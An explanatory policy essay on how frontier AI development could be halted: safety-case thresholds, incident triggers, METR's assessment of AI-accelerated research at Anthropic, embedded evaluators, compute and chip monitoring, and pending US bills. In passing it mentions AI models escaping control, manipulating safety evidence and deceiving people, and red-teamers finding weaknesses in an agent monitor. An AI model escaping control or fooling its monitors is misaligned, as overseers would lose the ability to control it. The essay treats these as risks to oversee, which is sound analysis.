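Anthropic replaced its old list of required safeguards with a recommendation that developers make a strong case that their models are safe. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A fixed list may require safeguards that later prove useless and omit vital ones.

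The argument can change as models improve. For a model with access to sensitive systems, a developer might first argue that the model is not capable enough to do serious, irreversible damage unnoticed. Once the model is that capable, the developer needs other evidence, such as close monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and tests showing that it does not tend to deceive people. At the most advanced level, AI may have done much of the research behind the argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models could have manipulated the evidence.

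If a rule requires a halt whenever the developer's argument that its model is safe fails, the developer bears the burden of proof. A lack of evidence can then be enough to require a halt, which is useful for dangers that nobody knows how to test for. A regulator could demand the argument before training starts, but much of it would then be a forecast.

The new recommendations are less precise than the old list of safeguards. An outsider could check whether a company had installed a safeguard on that list. Now a developer would have to show that certain people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700 is significant. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should probably decide which arguments are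 adequate. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding. A simple number could then determine when a developer must present its argument, and reviewers would only have to judge whether the argument is good enough.

### A serious incident

An incident trigger requires a halt after a specified event, such as a model breaking into a computer system outside the company. Judging danger from an incident takes much less inference than judging it from a test score, because the model has already done something dangerous in real conditions. An incident can also help engineers find a cause of the behavior. For example, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

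A trigger based on serious incidents could come too late, because the first one could be the catastrophe itself. The rule therefore needs to count near misses as well, and to define them in advance so that a company can't decide afterwards that an event was too minor to matter.

Incident triggers can penalize the companies that monitor their models most closely. Suppose two companies' models each make ten attempts to escape, and the rule requires a halt after three detected attempts. The company that detects 90% of attempts finds nine and has to stop, while the one that detects 20% finds two and continues. The rule therefore also has to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

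### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A low trigger catches 19 of them but also stops 98 harmless models. A high trigger stops only 20 harmless models but misses six dangerous ones. The low trigger therefore catches five more dangerous models and stops 78 more harmless ones. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about 16 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

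The difference is far greater if the danger is a global catastrophe and the halt lasts a few weeks. But 98 of the low trigger's 117 alarms, or 84%, are false. Employees who have seen about five false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously, and the company will want to raise the trigger.

One solution is to respond in two steps. A low trigger could require closer testing and limits on who can use the model, and a full halt would follow only if the new tests were also worrying or were inconclusive. But the extra testing has to finish within the time the safety margin allows, or the model may become dangerous while people are still testing it.

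How high the trigger should be set also depends on how quickly developers can show that a halted model is harmless. If they can clear a false alarm in two weeks, a low trigger delays them only briefly. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a false alarm could halt development for years, and a company writing its own rule will be tempted to set the trigger so high that it never fires.

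## How outsiders check whether a trigger has been met

A company that writes its own trigger usually also holds the evidence about whether its models have met it. In 2026 the outside group METR took an unusually close look at one such case, spending eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated research threshold.

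### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic would meet this threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it doubled the pace of progress. In the policy's example, doubling the pace turns a 9-fold yearly gain into an 81-fold one.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the other conditions for a doubling. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. It must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen also counts.

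Making researchers twice as productive is not enough. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail anyway.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the company's models, and METR thought the survey's small sample and coarse questions made it nearly useless for judging the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

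In August Anthropic published a new Risk Report, covering its models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's new production code. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

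METR, which had access to the private version, calculated in its review of 5 November that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" was true, but "about 2" would have been more informative. A 9-fold yearly gain becomes 76-fold at 1.97 times the normal pace and 81-fold at twice the pace, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

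In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published a broader assessment the same day, which included newer models and covered the period up to October. It compared recent progress with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

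| What METR looked at | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, including what METR could not publish | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic staff's guesses about their own work | About 12 times |

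The last figure came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR gave it little weight. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to dismiss. Anthropic may have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's own two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

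METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Anthropic's rule requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling, so the other 20% of the acceleration can count towards the doubling. It would have taken more evidence to trigger a rule that counted only AI's contribution.

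When the numbers are this uncertain, the burden of proof matters more than the estimate. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that required action whenever a doubling could not be ruled out would have applied, but a rule that required strong evidence of a doubling would not. In the policy's example, the low end of that interval corresponds to a 27-fold gain in a year and the high end to a 470-fold gain.

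Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

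The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document is about a single model, while the other statement is about the company's future progress. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already close to making it on 2 November, before METR published anything.

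### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, using or releasing any model. The company has promised to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models can show they are containing the risk. It has not said that either condition applies. The delays it announced on 30 November went beyond what the determination required.

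The policy contains plans for a company that has reached this point. Anthropic intends to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". Anthropic also has bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, and it plans to make its own testers better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in those programmes combined. Its Risk Reports must describe progress on these plans, and outsiders will review the reports.

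These measures are useful, especially the records, because the filing warns that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of the company's research as AI does more of it. But Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A company with a proper halt rule would have worked out the implications beforehand.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned about it from a document written for investors. Investors can sue a company if its share prospectus misleads them, but readers of a Risk Report have no comparable right.

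### Late evidence and missing evidence

METR published its conclusion about the July models 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic made about 32 weeks' worth of normal progress in that time. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to do the work, train a model with it and test the model before any improvement appears in the scores. Anthropic's determination relied on a forecast, so it did not have to wait for those scores. But Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

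Outsiders also could not have found the acceleration from Anthropic's released models alone. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. METR could include them only because Anthropic provided their scores and the date each became available to most of its staff.

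Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected, including data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and about fifteen interviews, though the company could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

METR reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a fairly good reason, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress should not speed up everyone else. But it is also convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material would have helped other developers. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

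Some outsiders can still be shown evidence that is redacted for the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report by subpoena. Anthropic could also let a second group of evaluators examine the same material without seeing METR's conclusions. If the two groups reached similar estimates, the public would have a much better reason to believe them, and competitors still wouldn't see the redacted evidence.

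### Evaluators inside the company

METR's assessment was partly a trial of using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have ongoing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models.

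This would fix two weaknesses of tests done just before release, which come too late to affect training and do not cover models that stay inside the company. It would also help outsiders check promises that only the company's own records can confirm. To check whether Anthropic had waited 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, for example, someone would have to see who had used the model and for what.

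Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

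Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It can afford to work without payment because it has other funding. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

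In the autumn of 2026, METR got better terms for publishing its work on Anthropic. For a September review of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the different terms of the October review.

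| Published in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Review and edit it |
| 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Veto it or remove any part, though it did neither |
| 5 November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Remove non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether it mattered |

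If METR had not been allowed to disclose that material was redacted, its November assessment would have appeared to rest mainly on the benchmark scores, and readers would not have known that stronger evidence existed. Anthropic can still require the embedded team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

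Other companies have gone less far. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring. These tests were demanding, but the testers left afterward and could not see whether a company kept its promises over the following months. Several companies have since pledged to the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which could mean anything from a short visit to a permanent team.

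Giving outsiders this access creates a security risk, because attackers can try to steal a company's secrets from the evaluator. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes nothing sensitive was taken in either incident.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

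Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is misleading because METR is too small and too close to the AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

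Gyges made this criticism in September. METR has since shown more independence than the criticism would suggest. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published a finding that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. But friendship may affect which questions evaluators think of asking, and one critical report does not rule that out. The team's small size is also a problem. The November assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, very few to examine a company whose own researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

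Gyges's most serious objection is that METR lacks authority. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its practices or restrict its business, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can only advise, like the monitoring committee of a medical trial. If it discovered that Anthropic was breaking a commitment, it could tell the company and then the public, subject to redactions.

Bank supervisors publish much less than METR, and their reports on individual banks are normally secret. This secrecy is tolerable because supervisors have the legal power to act on what they find. METR can only publicize its findings, so a redaction weakens it far more than secrecy weakens a bank supervisor. Even supervisors with legal power can act too slowly, though. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had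 not made it fix them quickly enough.

### How anyone would know that work had stopped

Once a company has agreed or been ordered to halt, somebody has to check that it has stopped. An embedded evaluator could do much of this at a company that cooperates. If the company does not cooperate, or is in another country, inspectors would need evidence that is harder to hide, and the best candidate is the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity.

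A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide from a power company. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so the run would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Smaller runs would be much easier to hide, and many strong models take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips also need less power for the same work.

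### Records of computing use

Data centres already record which jobs run on which chips and for how long. An auditor can add up the computing these jobs used and compare the total with the chips' capacity. The auditor can also check the records against the electricity bill, because a busy chip uses several times as much power as an idle one.

A company's account of how it used its chips has to be nearly complete. If a company has 100,000 of these chips and cannot explain what 5% of them were doing for six months, those chips could have done a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Chips break down and jobs crash, so an honest company could easily have a gap of that size.

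Records also have to describe each job accurately. One way to check this is for the company to save copies of a model's weights at regular points during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks random segments of training between saved copies and repeats them on the company's computers. If the records are accurate, each repeat should produce almost the same weights as the next saved copy. If the company has falsified 5% of the segments, an inspector who repeats 60 of them has a 95% chance of catching at least one. This method confirms that a recorded run happened as described, but it can't reveal a run that the company left out of its records.

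Monitoring a developer's chips works better for checking a halt to pre-training than a halt to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and on the chips this looks a lot like answering customers' questions. A company that had promised to halt reinforcement learning might be able to disguise it as ordinary business. Use of a model by the company's own researchers is even harder to distinguish from customer use, because the chips do the same work whoever sends the request. An inspector would need logs of who sent each request, and perhaps the requests themselves.

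### Chip tracking

The simplest way to track where chips are is to record each chip's serial number when the manufacturer sells it and require the owner to report any resale. This depends on owners being honest, so chips could also contain a secret key that identifies them over the internet. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

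Chip tracking could reveal that 5,000 chips had left a registered data centre. It would not show what the chips were doing or who was using them, because a company can rent chips in another country without moving any. A chip that stops responding might be in a secret data centre or might be broken. Tracking also misses chips sold without a key, unless the owner agrees to add something equivalent. A determined government could try to extract a chip's key and put it in a different device.

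### Site inspections

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the sales records, and read the electricity meters. They can also check the cables, because pre-training requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data very quickly, while a group of a few dozen can answer customers' questions by itself. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast connections between groups while letting the company continue to serve customers, and return without warning to check that nobody had replaced them. This would make pre-training a large model easier to detect and much slower.

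Removing the connections would do less to stop reinforcement learning, because separate groups of chips can attempt tasks independently and share the results later. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, so inspectors would have to keep tightening the limits.

An inspection covers only the places that inspectors know about. Satellite images can show new buildings with large cooling systems and power lines, and sales records can show that chips are missing, but a few thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. No inspection of hardware would detect a researcher working out a better training method on a whiteboard, and the company could use that method as soon as the halt ended.

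If a company halted development by switching off its chips, anybody with access to the electricity meter could confirm it. But the same chips can usually both train models and serve customers, so the company would also lose its income. To keep serving customers during a halt, it has to let inspectors see enough of its work to distinguish that from training.

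## Who decides, inside companies and in government

At the leading AI companies, a senior executive usually has to order the halt once someone has checked the evidence. That executive also has to run the business that the halt would hurt. US officials sometimes intervene, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026, but no federal law sets out when they may halt an AI model or how the company can appeal. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would do this, but Congress had passed none of them.

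### Two people at Anthropic

Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

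The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This extra check is sensible because a company with a careless rival can use marginal risk to justify almost any model. But Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, so they have much influence over how large that role appears. If they conclude that the total risk is low, they don't need a marginal-risk argument or anyone else's approval.

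Anthropic can also start using a powerful model internally between Risk Reports. Once it determines that the model poses significant new risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them, and the next Risk Report has to review the decision to use the model. The board and the Trust may not examine that decision until staff have used the model for months.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with most of its staff. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and can take the complaint to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary of these complaints every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

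Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto.

The founders' voting shares could strengthen or weaken the Trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. If that required 75% of the votes, founders with 30% could block any change, which would protect the Trust from investors who thought it too cautious. With 60%, they could still block changes, but would need only another 15% to take the Trust's powers away. Amodei is one of the founders, so the more votes they hold, the more the Trust depends on the people it is supposed to check.

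### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a safety committee of the board can overrule them. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the company agreed that this committee could halt a release even if the release was allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

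On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because the committee can stop any release, however the executives justify it. But the agreement describes a power over releases, not over training or internal use, which OpenAI considers its highest-risk work.

A board's legal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. A board that ordered an unpopular halt could face a similar revolt, although this dispute was not about halting a particular model.

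Under Google DeepMind's framework, the plan for handling a dangerous model goes to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Their members work for Google, and no outside body has to agree. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which give them just over half of all the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

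### What the states can do

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). ML Strategies notes that the Illinois law, SB 315, is the first to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

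None of the three laws sets up a procedure for the state to order a halt. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left the ban out. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in in less than an hour. A state could ask a court to stop a dangerous activity under general laws, such as those on public nuisance, but it would have to persuade a judge that those laws apply to AI.

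California may go further, as the governor's office recommended state safety standards and more oversight in November 2026. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes these recommendations and two proposals in Congress as allowing emergency shutdowns. It points out that a law authorising a shutdown is easy to write, but somebody has to know what evidence justifies one and whether the shutdown procedure works. None of the three proposals had become law by 23 November.

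### How Washington intervenes now

The federal government mostly relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed in September. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The White House task force on AI has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January.

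An auditor hired under the Accord cannot order a halt, and a company that ignores the auditor breaks no law. Companies may still cooperate, because they sell to the government and want to avoid harsher rules. OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-5.6 when officials became worried about it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Unlike the current practice, a law could require officials to give reasons and let a company appeal.

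If a company refused to cooperate, the president would need authority from an existing statute. The most discussed is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

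A president who wanted a halt could argue that the power to allocate facilities under the Defense Production Act includes moving data centres from training to other work. This has some logic, because the Act gives the president wide discretion and a dangerous model could threaten national defence. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things made. The Supreme Court also expects clear wording from Congress before the executive takes decisions of great economic and political importance, and "allocate" does not clearly cover ordering a halt. In 1952, the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

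The government could also use the Act to make AI less safe. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions on military use of its models.

Export controls are more practical against a model already in use. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The June order against Anthropic similarly targeted foreign nationals. But export controls would be a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model with American staff.

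The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a published safety promise. Its former chair, Lina Khan, has argued that the agency could be much more aggressive with AI companies. The FTC's authority is probably the legally safest of these powers, but a case can take months or years. No existing statute lets the government halt training inside a company quickly and on secure legal ground.

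### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The July text's unusually detailed halt rule would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

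The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from one incident. The July bill restored that requirement, so a model likely to help with six separate attacks that each kill ten people would fall below the threshold.

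In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without first hearing from the company, but would have to explain in writing why there was no time to hear from it. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company that asked for a hearing on the last possible day could be under a provisional order until day 45 and a final order until day 135. A clinical hold on a drug trial, by contrast, lasts until the regulator lifts it.

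The order would also have to state its restart condition and describe anything the company could do to remove the danger. The company could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. These provisions would address most of Anthropic's complaint that the June order gave it no specific reasons.

Courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A federal court in Washington, DC, would then consider whether the decision was reasonable and lawful, rather than whether the judges would have made the same one. The halt would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

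The Secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security but could overrule them. That would allow quick decisions, but it would also let a politician with no technical background halt a model against the advice of the government's own expert, or refuse to halt one that the expert thought dangerous. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

The order would automatically cover modified versions of the halted model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would prevent one of the easier ways to evade a halt. The order may not cover a successor that the halted model helped design, if none of the halted model's outputs were in the successor's training data.

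A more basic problem with the July text is its definition of a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. If Anthropic's count includes all their training, the Secretary could not halt them under this bill, however dangerous they were. The bill would let officials raise the threshold as technology improves, but not lower it.

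### Four ways to block a model

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a stronger bill, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have proposed another, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained.

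The table adds a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress before Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they can stop | What is needed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use and deployment | Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July and since revised |
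| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Release | Developer must obtain approval first | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Release, with separate emergency halt orders | Model must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Release and use | Commerce persuades the court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Not introduced; parts under revision |

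The MONITOR Act's licensing system has an advantage over emergency orders because a model stays unreleased if the evidence is unclear, whereas an official using an emergency power has to decide that the evidence is strong enough to act. A developer refused approval could normally challenge the refusal in federal court, but would have to hold the model back in the meantime. Like any rule tied to release, though, the licensing system could leave months of internal use unchecked.

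The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other proposals. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or the inputs used to build them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

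The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. In her office's press release for the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the current pace continues, the length of task that the best public models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work.

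Like every emergency power, those in all three bills and Anthropic's draft leave no safety margin if an official has to wait for an immediate danger. The danger from a training run that will produce a dangerous model in eight months is hard to call imminent, although stopping the run early might be much safer and cheaper. The MONITOR and SAFE bills partly make up for this by also requiring approval or safety standards in advance.

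A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

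None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had passed House committees since the start of the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

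### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's principles

Anthropic's draft has nearly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

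The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who has to persuade whom. Under the Act, the Secretary halts the model and the company then tries to get the order overturned, whereas the draft requires the Commerce Department to make a detailed case to a federal court before any halt. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

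Suppose the government's experts think a model could help cause a deadly cyberattack, the company's experts disagree, and both sides have reasonable evidence. A court reviewing a halt ordered under the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it in place, because the Secretary's decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who found the two sides equally convincing would probably refuse to order a halt.

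Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noted that the court would also have to consider how a halt would harm the company, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model continue. Evaluators would not need a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it might make some halts harder to obtain than they are today.

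After the June order, Anthropic had a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved, because a mistaken order can be very expensive. A 45-day order that stopped all sales at a company selling $50 billion a year would cost it about $6 billion, six times the damage that counts as a catastrophe under either bill. Most orders would cover only one model, or one use of it, and would cost much less. But a judge could protect companies almost as well by reviewing the order within a few days of the halt. A mistaken order would then cost the company a few days' sales, while the public would still be protected whenever the government was right to act.

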